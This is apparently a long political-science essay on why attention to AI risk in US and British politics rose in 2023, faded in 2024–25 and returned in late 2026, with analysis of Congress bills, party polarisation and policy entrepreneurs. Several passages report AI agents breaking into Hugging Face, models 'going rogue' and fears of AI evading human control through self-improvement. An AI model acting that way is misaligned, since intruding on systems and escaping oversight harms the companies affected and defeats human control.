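In 2023, some advocates had used the example of engineered pathogens to make AI risk vivid to politicians. According to Leicht, this led some decision-makers to believe the danger was more urgent than the evidence justified. When studies then suggested that the models of the time gave little help to would-be attackers, the advocates lost credibility. Policy organisations had usually hedged their claims, but the caveats were lost in short meetings and press coverage.

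When Anthropic added safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, officials who had concluded a year earlier that the warnings were overblown had to take them seriously again, but their governments had other priorities at the time.

There was no disaster in 2023, when attention was high, so a lack of visible harm cannot by itself explain why attention later fell. But people can take a warning less seriously as time passes and nothing happens, even if whoever gave it never said the danger was immediate. This is roughly the reverse of a focusing event, and it fits what happened next. Whittlestone suggested that a startling new capability or a prominent failure might revive political interest, and attention returned within two months of the Hugging Face break-in.

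### Two changes of government

Britain and the United States are useful to compare because they changed governments within seven months of each other. If politicians simply dislike whatever their predecessors did, both new governments should have dropped the work on AI safety.

When Labour took office in July 2024, it kept the AI Safety Institute that Rishi Sunak had founded. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had promised during the campaign to give the institute a basis in law, so Labour's complaint in opposition was that the Conservatives had relied too much on voluntary promises. In the United States, by contrast, the Republican platform of July 2024 pledged to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office.

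A change of government lowers attention when the new government has campaigned against the policy, which was true in the United States but not in Britain. This explains the speed of the American reversal very well, but almost nothing about Britain, where seven months passed between the election and the clearest signs of a shift away from AI risk.

Those signs came about three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Opinio Juris attributes them to Britain aligning itself with the new American priorities. That is plausible, since Britain wanted American investment and its institute depended on access to American companies' models. If so, the change of government that mattered in Britain was the American one. Alternatively, the Labour government may have been short of money and would have put growth first whoever was president. Both explanations could be true, and officials' papers would be needed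 to separate them.

The comparison also covers only two countries, Britain and the United States, which differ in their constitutions, the size of their AI industries and much else. It can rule out a simple claim about new governments, but it cannot establish a better one.

### How an issue acquires a party

Republicans and Democrats in the United States mostly cooperated on AI until about 2022, so an explanation is needed for why AI safety became associated with one party. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines state legislatures in that early period to find out why the parties cooperated and what might end their cooperation.

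In December 2021, researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. Large majorities in both parties wanted action. Of all respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96% supported managing it carefully. When asked to choose whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy to address, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose major concern.

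The parties disagreed more about what to do. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted lighter oversight, and they gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies. The parties also disagreed about police use of AI, with 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thinking the risks outweighed the benefits. They barely differed on driverless cars.

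The survey's response rate was only about 2%, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The sample was otherwise fairly representative, though Republicans made up 65% of it, compared with 54% of all state legislators. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap between the parties had to be about 17 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the parties could really disagree even where the survey found "no significant difference".

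Jacobson and colleagues therefore also read the hearings, debates and votes on four laws that regulated AI.

In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on the software courts use to judge whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. A trade association for bail companies, which would lose business if courts released more people without bail, had helped write it. The bill's supporters first warned of racial bias, and opponents called the bias speculative. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued instead that nobody could see how the software worked. The legislature removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement for public access, and passed the bill unanimously.

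In the same year, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties supported it. A bloc of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, although the amendment had no means of enforcement.

Two Colorado bills provide the sharpest contrast. A 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, the state restricted police and school use of facial recognition. Six academics supported that bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it.

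From these cases and the survey, Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible "partisan triggers".

| Trigger | What helped the parties agree | What divided them |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Secrecy, privacy and other problems that seemed new | Racial bias and other disputes that predated AI |
| Policy tool | Telling people about AI and asking for consent | Mandatory reporting and more government capacity |
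| Stakeholders | Academics, and established industries that AI threatened | Business on one side, civil rights groups on the other |
| Policy subsystem | Government's own use of AI, or education | Criminal justice or insurance on its own |

Campaigners engage in "subsystem shopping" when they present an issue as part of a subject where it is likely to win more support, rather than taking it to a more sympathetic institution. The supporters of the facial recognition bill stayed in the same legislature but presented the issue as one about schools as well as policing, which made it harder for Republicans to treat it as another argument about the police. This is possible only while an issue is new enough that nobody is sure which subject it belongs to.

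The effects of the four triggers are hard to separate. Colorado's two bills differed in subject, witnesses and the kind of business affected, so we can't know which difference won Republican support. The facial recognition law also paused new purchases, a strict measure of the kind that is supposed to divide the parties. All four cases were bills that passed, as Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge, so the study leaves out any bills that failed because of partisanship.

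The study's data end in 2022, before the alarm over ChatGPT, and none of the laws concerned catastrophic risk, so it cannot show when or why the parties divided over AI risk. But it suggests possible causes, and several of the triggers it identifies were present in 2023 and 2024, though the study itself does not apply them to AI risk. Biden's order used a compulsory tool, the duty to report test results. It also dealt with dangerous models in the same document as civil rights and equity, which Republicans already opposed, so politicians who disliked one part had an easy reason to reject the whole order.

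The Trump administration seems to have treated extinction risk and bias as a single subject, although researchers on the two had spent 2023 arguing about how different they were. Opinio Juris reports that the American standards agency told scientists working with its testing centre to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of expected skills.

The parties never divided completely, however. A Democratic governor vetoed California's safety bill, and in 2025 almost every senator of both parties voted to let states keep their AI laws. R Street mentions bipartisan support for a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on mild measures can be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party supports them as a first step and the other supports them to avoid going further. The parties may therefore have disagreed from the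 start, even when they seemed to agree.

### The race with China

Competition can push AI risk aside by taking up officials' limited time and by raising the worry that safety rules might help a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and shares in American technology companies then fell sharply. Vance spoke at the Paris AI summit three weeks after the release.

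American worry about Chinese AI was several years old by then. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, just before attention to AI risk began to rise, and in 2023 it took the lead on both competition with China and AI risk. So the rivalry alone does not displace concern about safety. It could even support some of that concern, since a government that fears China has good reason to protect its companies' models from theft and to find out what those models can do.

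Politicians probably used the rivalry with China differently in 2025. In 2023 it was one of several reasons to pay attention to AI, but by 2025 Cruz was using it as a reason to "remove restraints". The opponents of regulation may have done their own subsystem shopping, as Jacobson and colleagues call it, by moving AI from consumer protection to competition with China, where they could expect support from both parties.

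The French case suggests that a wider concern with competitiveness mattered more than concern about China in particular. France signed the Bletchley Declaration, but in the autumn of 2023 it was already resisting strict EU rules for general-purpose models, and it had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. Neither boredom with AI risk nor a new president can explain this resistance, since attention to the issue was then at its height and France had the same president throughout. Labour's emphasis on growth also fits a concern with competitiveness, although Britain had no realistic prospect of overtaking China.

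Competitiveness therefore explains the fall in the most countries, while the change of president best explains why American policy turned so quickly. Neither was enough to keep attention low. In September 2026 Trump was still president and the race with China continued, but AI risk returned to the agenda anyway. The absence of visible harm now looks more important than it did at the time. It probably did not cause the fall, but it meant that nothing stopped politicians from losing interest when they had other reasons to.

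### Whether the issue became routine

Another view is that attention to AI risk did not really fall. Leaders hold a summit when a problem is new and move on once they have set up an office to handle it. On this view, the quiet of 2024 and 2025 meant that governments had started working on the problem, a possibility Kingdon's list allows for.

Peters and Hogwood provide some general support. They collected 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the American federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity then fell, but in several areas it stayed above its level before the peak, and a much larger share of it consisted of replacing existing organisations. They had polls on public concern for 12 areas. In seven of these, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in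 the following decade.

Their evidence for a lasting rise is uneven. The yearly number of changes about doubled in welfare but fell in transport, which they also count as a success for the theory. Transport had 59 changes in the 27 years before the peak decade and 22 in the 12 and a half years after it. A reorganisation also does not necessarily mean that anyone cares more about the problem.

The routine view fits Europe well, because officials there spent the quiet years preparing to enforce a law. It also fits Britain fairly well, because the British institute helped lead the international network's second and third joint tests of AI models. Companies also began reporting their safety practices to the OECD, under a code of conduct that the G7 had agreed in 2023.

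The United States is hard to explain as a case of delegation. It stayed out of those two joint tests and, with Britain, proposed removing "safety" from the network's name, which the other members rejected. Politicians who have delegated a subject usually stop mentioning it, but Vance told a summit that he would not be discussing AI safety, which was a kind of attention, though a hostile one.

Routine work also depends on politicians leaving it alone. In 1972 Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for President Johnson's War on Poverty, as an institution that had outlasted public interest in its cause. President Nixon began to dismantle it in 1973. Congress replaced it with another agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981 under President Reagan.

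## Attention without a law: Congress and other governments in late 2026

Dozens of members of Congress called for action on AI risk in September 2026, but none of their bills to regulate the most advanced AI had passed by 4 December. Kingdon's multiple streams theory mainly explains how issues reach the agenda, and covers much less of what happens to a proposal afterwards. A later extension of the theory covers that stage.

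### Two windows

In *Straightening the Three Streams* (2015), Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer extend Kingdon's framework by splitting its single coupling into two, each with its own window.

The agenda window is the kind Kingdon described. If a policy entrepreneur uses it well, a worked-out text, such as a bill, soon follows. A decision window then opens, and the job changes from winning attention to winning votes. An elected politician who backs the bill has to assemble a majority and get past anyone able to block it, usually by offering concessions, making package deals, and reminding others of the problem so that blocking the bill looks politically risky.

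Later versions of the framework turn this into hypotheses. A proposal is more likely to pass if:

- its sponsor holds an elected leadership position;
- nobody outside the sponsor's party can veto it;
- supporters can combine rival proposals into one package;
- voters care about the problem.

Congress makes this second stage hard. The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor. Most bills in the Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. There is also a deadline, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends and their sponsors have to start again. (The extension's inventors were not writing about AI, and its application to 2026 here is not theirs.)

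### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months, giving up his equity. He wrote on 8 September that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Colleagues still at the company publicly agreed. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

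Support from current employees made the warning harder to dismiss as a former employee's complaint. The warning also came less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and WPLG, a Miami television station, presented the two together in *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026).

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. On a daytime talk show, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". On 13 September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*).

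Some members doubted the warning but still wanted Congress to act. One senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of whoever makes them. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly so that other members' staff would not have to learn the subject. A member's support for the committee is therefore weak evidence that they believed in extinction risk.

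Critics on the left questioned the need for new legislation. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone should panic when existing laws were available. They also suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. President Trump, who wanted much less regulation than they did, also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Existing law can punish a break-in after it happens, but it is less clear that it could make a company test a model beforehand, which several of the new bills were meant to do.

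### What the bills would have done

Members of Congress had already introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill in September 2025. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules.

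The table covers six proposals prominent in mid-September. It draws mainly on Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and reporting by Solender and by Everett and Gold.

| Sponsors | Main idea | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), House | Large developers publish safety frameworks that cover "catastrophic risk"; state laws on AI development give way for three years | Support from some safety advocates and Democrats, who disliked overriding the states |
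| Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D), Senate | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | A commitment from Senate leaders to hold a vote |
| Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R), House | Powerful models need a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Time on the House floor |
| John Kennedy (R), Senate | A kill switch that companies control | A way past the objection of a single senator |
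| Bernie Sanders (I), Senate, and Greg Casar (D), House | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | A Republican partner |
| John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D), Senate | An update of their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability | A published text |

Only the proposal from Sanders and Casar directly addressed extinction risk. The others dealt with AI risk more broadly, through disclosure, testing or the ability to turn a system off. In their letter asking for a vote, which Solender obtained, Hawley and Blumenthal based their case on the danger to "our cyber infrastructure". That was probably sensible politics, since senators who thought Coxon was exaggerating could still worry about hacking.

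Of the two kill-switch bills, Kennedy's would have left the switch with the companies, while Lieu and Moran's would have let the government order its use. A company's own switch helps little if the company doesn't notice the problem, and some OpenAI staff had seen early signs of the July break-in without understanding them. But a government order is no quicker unless officials learn of the danger in time. Both bills therefore depend on the monitoring and testing that other bills were meant to provide.

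Congress might have combined these bills, since a testing programme, a duty to publish and a power to shut models down are compatible. Obernolte and Trahan had already tried a different package, which paired safety duties with limits on state law. Republicans and AI companies wanted the limits, but including them lost the bill Democratic votes. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Her condition left room for a deal in which Democrats would accept a single national standard for the industry if it was demanding enough, but nobody had negotiated one by mid-September.

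### Why Congress did not vote

Coxon resigned eight weeks before the election. The House was due to meet on only four more days before it, then recess for six weeks. Even a popular bill would have had trouble getting through both chambers in that time.

The House leaders who controlled those days kept AI risk off the decision agenda. Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. He did set aside time for a bill on data centres, so AI in general was on the House's decision agenda that same week.

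Senate leaders were more open to legislation but no quicker to act. Thune, then the majority leader, was working on a bill but wondered aloud whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not see a solution that was ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post.

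Kennedy tried to avoid the queue by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. He told Everett and Gold that a fuller AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably during the "lame duck" too, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Because any senator can block a bill brought this way, unanimous consent works best for bills that require little of anyone.

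Trump was the other obstacle. On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". Fifteen days later the White House unveiled its accord with AI companies, and his task force followed in October. Trump may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have wanted to satisfy worried voters without a law. Either way, a president can make an accord or set up a task force without a majority in Congress, which helps explain why the first official response came from the White House.

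Lack of time does not seem to fully explain why Congress had passed none of the main AI bills by early December. Johnson's stated reasons were about China and innovation, and more session days would not have answered them. Congress also had a chance to pass the bills when it returned after the election, though this is weak evidence because lame-duck sessions are short and crowded with spending and defence bills.

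Crises sometimes produce laws that both parties support. Solender points to the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, passed $1.2 trillion of infrastructure spending, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law and the first major gun safety law in decades. President Biden wanted all three. In September 2026, AI legislation lacked the president's support, although several Republicans in Congress were willing to act.

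### What the midterms changed

The elections of 3 November opened a political window. From January 2027, Democrats and the two independents who sit with them will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, up from 47. Democrats will hold at least 260 of the 435 House seats. Johnson and Thune will no longer control what comes up for a vote.

The result is not clear evidence that voters wanted action on AI risk. Mesa writes in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (2026) that the Democrats "leaned on AI skepticism" in the campaign, but scepticism about AI includes anger over data centres and jobs. In an earlier article, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026), Mesa attributed the party's recovery to strong candidates and Trump's erratic leadership.

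AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer of New York, and on 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both asking what they would do as leader. His three priorities for the new majority were affordability, accountability and AI safety (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted a "day-one plan" with outside evaluation of models, protection against cyber and biological threats, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested that senators consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI without human direction.

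Van Hollen's reply went further. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wanted mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. He also proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress closed it in 1995. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation and said the party would "hit the ground running" in January, while keeping America "at the forefront of innovation".

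Coxon had told reporters that he was most scared of AI being used to make itself more intelligent. Ten weeks later, two senators were discussing banning this. This was the closest that the fear behind the extinction warnings came to the centre of Senate politics that autumn, although neither senator's plan depended on accepting Coxon's forecast. Researchers had warned about self-improving AI for decades, so the timing does not show that Coxon brought the idea to the Senate.

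Schumer was elected Senate majority leader on 1 December, defeating Van Hollen (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*). The result matters for AI mainly because of the filibuster, which allows 41 senators to hold up most bills. Van Hollen had argued that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI, and he wanted to change how the filibuster works. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) describes Schumer as the more moderate choice, so the 60-vote threshold is likely to survive, at least at first.

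### Committees and competing plans

Several Democrats wanted a new committee as well as new laws. Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee in September, and Lieu privately suggested the same to House leaders. Ben Ray Luján called for one in the Senate on 29 September, as Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Hickenlooper also favoured a Senate committee, while Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers.

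A committee would help keep AI risk on the governmental agenda, because its members and staff would have a reason to hold hearings after news coverage had faded. It would do less to get a law passed. Select committees in Congress often investigate without the power to send bills to the floor, and existing committees tend to defend their jurisdiction. Some House members had already objected to Lieu's idea for that reason. A new committee could even delay a bill if leaders told everyone to wait for its report.

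Investigations are easier to start than laws are to pass because the majority can run them alone. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the investigations lawmakers have promised for after 3 January, when Democrats gain the power to compel witnesses and documents. Its categories include AI companies, data centres, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry. The entry for 23 November is about business conduct at the chipmaker Nvidia and alleged corruption at the Commerce Department, not AI risk.

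Other subjects will compete for the same leaders' time. On 3 December Hakeem Jeffries's office announced a task force for what it called the "largest-ever coordinated Congressional effort" against corruption. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat who had called AI regulation "so straightforward" in September, was by then planning one large data centre bill on electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to the trade news site Broadband Breakfast. The new majority could easily spend much of 2027 on AI while giving little attention to catastrophic risks.

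AI risk still drew attention, though. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) linked the party's plans to models that had "gone rogue" and to the fear that AI could escape human control altogether. Three months after Coxon's resignation, Democrats were still arguing that AI's rapid growth required action.

### A British proposal without a British bill

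On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

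Burnham's party won a large majority in 2024, so he faces far fewer obstacles to passing a law than there are in the United States. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill in September, but he indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026).

The British case suggests that vetoes don't explain every missing law, since Burnham could probably get a bill through Parliament. He has instead taken the decision to the G20, where agreement is much harder to reach because the group works by consensus and its members include the United States and China. Going there first is defensible, because most of the leading companies are American and a strict British law might lead them to end the AI Security Institute's voluntary access to their models. Seeking an international agreement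 is also a way to look active while avoiding a fight with those companies. Another year of delay would make avoidance the more likely explanation, while a British bill in 2027 would suggest that he had good reasons for going to the G20 first.

In the extension's terms, AI risk in Britain has an agenda window and a political entrepreneur, the prime minister, but he is promoting a compact instead of a law. The framework is better at explaining why a leader's bill fails than why a leader with a majority chooses not to introduce one.

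### How 2026 differed from 2023

The table compares the two surges in the United States.

| | 2023 | 2026, to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A popular chatbot, then public statements by experts | A resignation and colleagues' support for it, after AI agents had broken into a real company |
| Solutions at hand | Licensing, audits and a new regulator, mostly as ideas | Several drafted bills, and state laws to copy |
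| Party support | A president who wanted to act, and parties that had not clearly divided over AI risk | Members of both parties, against the president and the Speaker |
| Result | An executive order and a testing institute, but no law | A White House accord, a task force and investigations, but no law |

Congress passed no law on AI risk in either surge, but for different reasons. In 2023 the president was willing to act, but Congress had no mature proposal that both parties accepted. Schumer, who led the Senate then, held the AI Insight Forums, meetings with experts and executives that led to a 2024 roadmap covering innovation and national security as well as AI's harms. By 2026 the proposals were much further along, but the people who could block them were less willing to let them pass.

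This comparison supports the idea that agenda-setting and decisions need separate explanations. It also counts against the view that efforts in 2023 failed only because nothing had yet gone wrong. By September 2026 something had gone wrong, and Congress still passed no law, at least for the first three months.

The stronger trigger may still have mattered. In 2023 people worried mostly about what future models might do, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal could point to a break-in that had already happened. That probably helped produce the bipartisan bills and will probably make them harder to drop.

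### What the theory predicts for 2027

The extension predicts that the House is likely to pass some AI bill in 2027, because Democrats will control the floor, their leader has called for urgent action, and party discipline matters more than Republican votes. The main danger is that Democrats will disagree about how strict the bill should be. They have lost major bills that way before, and Mesa recalls that President Biden's Build Back Better plan collapsed in a fight among Democrats when they held the White House and both chambers.

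In the Senate, Schumer will need at least four Republican votes if the filibuster stays and every Democrat votes yes. That is possible, since Hawley, Kennedy and Cruz have each backed some kind of AI legislation. The need for Republican votes favours a bill that combines proposals from several sponsors, such as federal testing from Hawley and Blumenthal and a limit on state laws from Obernolte and Trahan.

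The presidency is the biggest obstacle to legislation. If Trump vetoed a bill and everybody voted, an override would take 11 Republican senators and about 29 Republican representatives. On the theory's assumptions, a strict bill that Trump opposes will probably fail. A milder one has better prospects, especially if he can present it as building on his own task force or if leaders attach it to a defence bill that he wants to sign. The task force's report on AI risk, due in February if it keeps to its 120 days, might give Republicans a reason to legislate, or let them say that the White House is already dealing with the issue.

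Two outcomes would count against the theory:

- Congress enacts a strict law although Trump opposes it throughout, Republican leaders get no concessions and public concern has faded. That would suggest that majorities, vetoes and bargaining matter less than the theory supposes.
- Trump and the leaders of both parties support the same bill, voters still care and there is plenty of time, but the bill fails anyway. Something the theory leaves out, such as lobbying by AI companies, would then have to explain the failure.

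Neither outcome alone would refute the theory, because it predicts only likelihoods. But these predictions are easier to check than most claims about policy windows. The date the new Congress meets was public long before anyone could know whether it would pass an AI law, so identifying the window doesn't depend on whether a law passed.

A better test would compare several AI bills in the same Congress. Bills on data centres, chip exports and the most advanced models will face the same president, Senate rules and calendar. If the first two pass and the third does not, those shared obstacles cannot fully explain the failure, and researchers would also have to look at how much voters cared about each problem and what each bill's sponsors could offer in exchange for votes.

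## Policy entrepreneurs in each phase

When Jacob Coxon's warning reached Congress in September 2026, some offices had already heard the case for taking extinction risk seriously. ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March that year, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Multiple streams theory gives such advocates a large role in explaining change, but a change that follows their advocacy may have had other causes.

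### Entrepreneurs and problem brokers

Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs hope to get something back for their efforts, such as a policy they believe in, a better job or just the enjoyment of taking part. They can work inside or outside government. Kingdon thought the successful ones usually had some claim to be heard, good connections or negotiating skill, and great persistence.

A job title doesn't show who is an entrepreneur, so in 2009 the political scientists Michael Mintrom and Phillipa Norman proposed looking at what people do. They described four activities:

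- Social acuity: knowing who matters in a policy field and what those people want.
- Defining problems: presenting an issue so that it gets attention, for example as a crisis or as a failure of existing policy.
- Building teams: recruiting allies with different skills and contacts, and forming coalitions that show how wide the support is.
- Leading by example: trying an idea out, so that it looks less risky to politicians.

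People whom Åsa Knaggård calls problem brokers also define problems, but they need not have a solution to offer. They use evidence, values or emotion to get policymakers to see a condition in a particular way. The same person can be both a broker and an entrepreneur.

Knaggård's distinction between problem brokering and entrepreneurship is useful for AI, although Knaggård was not writing about it. The 22-word extinction statement of May 2023 was problem brokering because it named a danger without proposing a remedy. The open letter two months earlier was entrepreneurship because it called for a pause. Ian Hogarth did both in Britain, first with an essay and then as head of the taskforce.

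Either label is easy to apply in hindsight. After a policy changes, researchers can nearly always find somebody who had argued for it, but they do much less research on people who argued just as hard for ideas that failed. A fairer test is to record what each person asked for and then check whether it happened.

### 2023: a witness, a convener and a network of advisers

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) quotes his remark that made headlines: "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

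Extinction hardly came up at the hearing, even though Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks later. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the retired New York University professor Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Senator Hawley asked about a more immediate concern, whether language models could manipulate undecided voters, and Altman said he was nervous about it.

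So the hearing did much more to raise AI risk on the agenda than to raise extinction risk. It also did a good deal to promote AI in general. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* argues that Altman treated ever more powerful AI as a certainty and left senators to discuss only when and how companies should release it. Blumenthal seems to have accepted this. At the next hearing in the series, he said he didn't think a pause was going to happen, and compared AI to a gold rush.

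By Mintrom and Norman's standards, Altman was good at defining the problem but much weaker at building a team. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and not for "the technology itself", which is nearly the opposite of licensing. Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework that September, but it never became law. By 2025 Altman was telling the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Whether he had changed his mind or the original proposal had never been very firm, he lacked the persistence that Kingdon thought essential.

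Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, could bring the different sides together, which Altman could not. Between September and December 2023, Schumer held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums with company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. One forum was about long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios", so extinction risk had a small place on the programme. In multiple streams theory, Schumer was a political entrepreneur, as Sunak was in Britain. The forums produced a roadmap and kept AI on the governmental agenda for months, but Schumer never chose a single proposal for everyone to support.

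Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and one recalled that Schumer's former top aide had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum. The connection may have helped Microsoft gain access, but the evidence is weak, since Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and Schumer would have invited it anyway.

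A quieter group worked inside congressional offices. Members of Congress have few staff who understand AI, and foundations with ties to effective altruism paid for fellowships that placed technology advisers in their offices. The best known of these programmes, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, received money from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of work on AI risk. Politico's reporting on this network caused a row in Washington that winter. According to VentureBeat, Politico described "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism, and an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the funders "an epic infiltration".

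Some people disputed that officials had been taken in. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense, told VentureBeat that people there had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, thought it was wrong to attribute the push for tighter security around AI models to cynical business calculation. But he saw a danger in how effective altruists think, because once people see the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk looks trivial.

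Unlike outside campaigners, a fellow has daily chances to act as a problem broker. But a fellow works for the member and can't vote, and one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that extra technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. If so, the fellowships could have moderated policy as well as alarmed people. Nobody appears to have compared offices that had fellows with similar offices that didn't, so claims that the network took over Washington rest mostly on counting where its members worked.

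### 2024 and 2025: lowering the issue

Most research on policy entrepreneurs is about people who want change, but people who want an issue to go away use many of the same methods. Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross called this agenda denial in a 1997 book. Opponents of an issue can ignore it, attack the people who raise it, or redefine it as something else. After 2023, opponents could no longer ignore AI risk, but they could still use the other two methods.

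Investors were already involved by late 2023, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund politicians who shared its views and "oppose candidates who aim to kill America's advanced technological future". One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such a threat can work before anyone spends any money, because a member of Congress who expects hostile advertising may choose to work on another issue.

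Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By 2026 it had raised more than $125 million from donors including Marc Andreessen, the venture firm's co-founder, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, according to cainhillier (2026) in *Capitol Hill Climbing*. It copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose own fund had $193 million for the 2026 elections. Eight of the largest technology firms also spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

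These sums are large, but the other side had Open Philanthropy's grants. Such grants pay for research, training and salaries over many years, and American charities may not campaign for or against candidates. A super PAC, by contrast, can target one legislator in one election. By 2026 the industry was divided, with some technology firms funding groups that favoured regulation.

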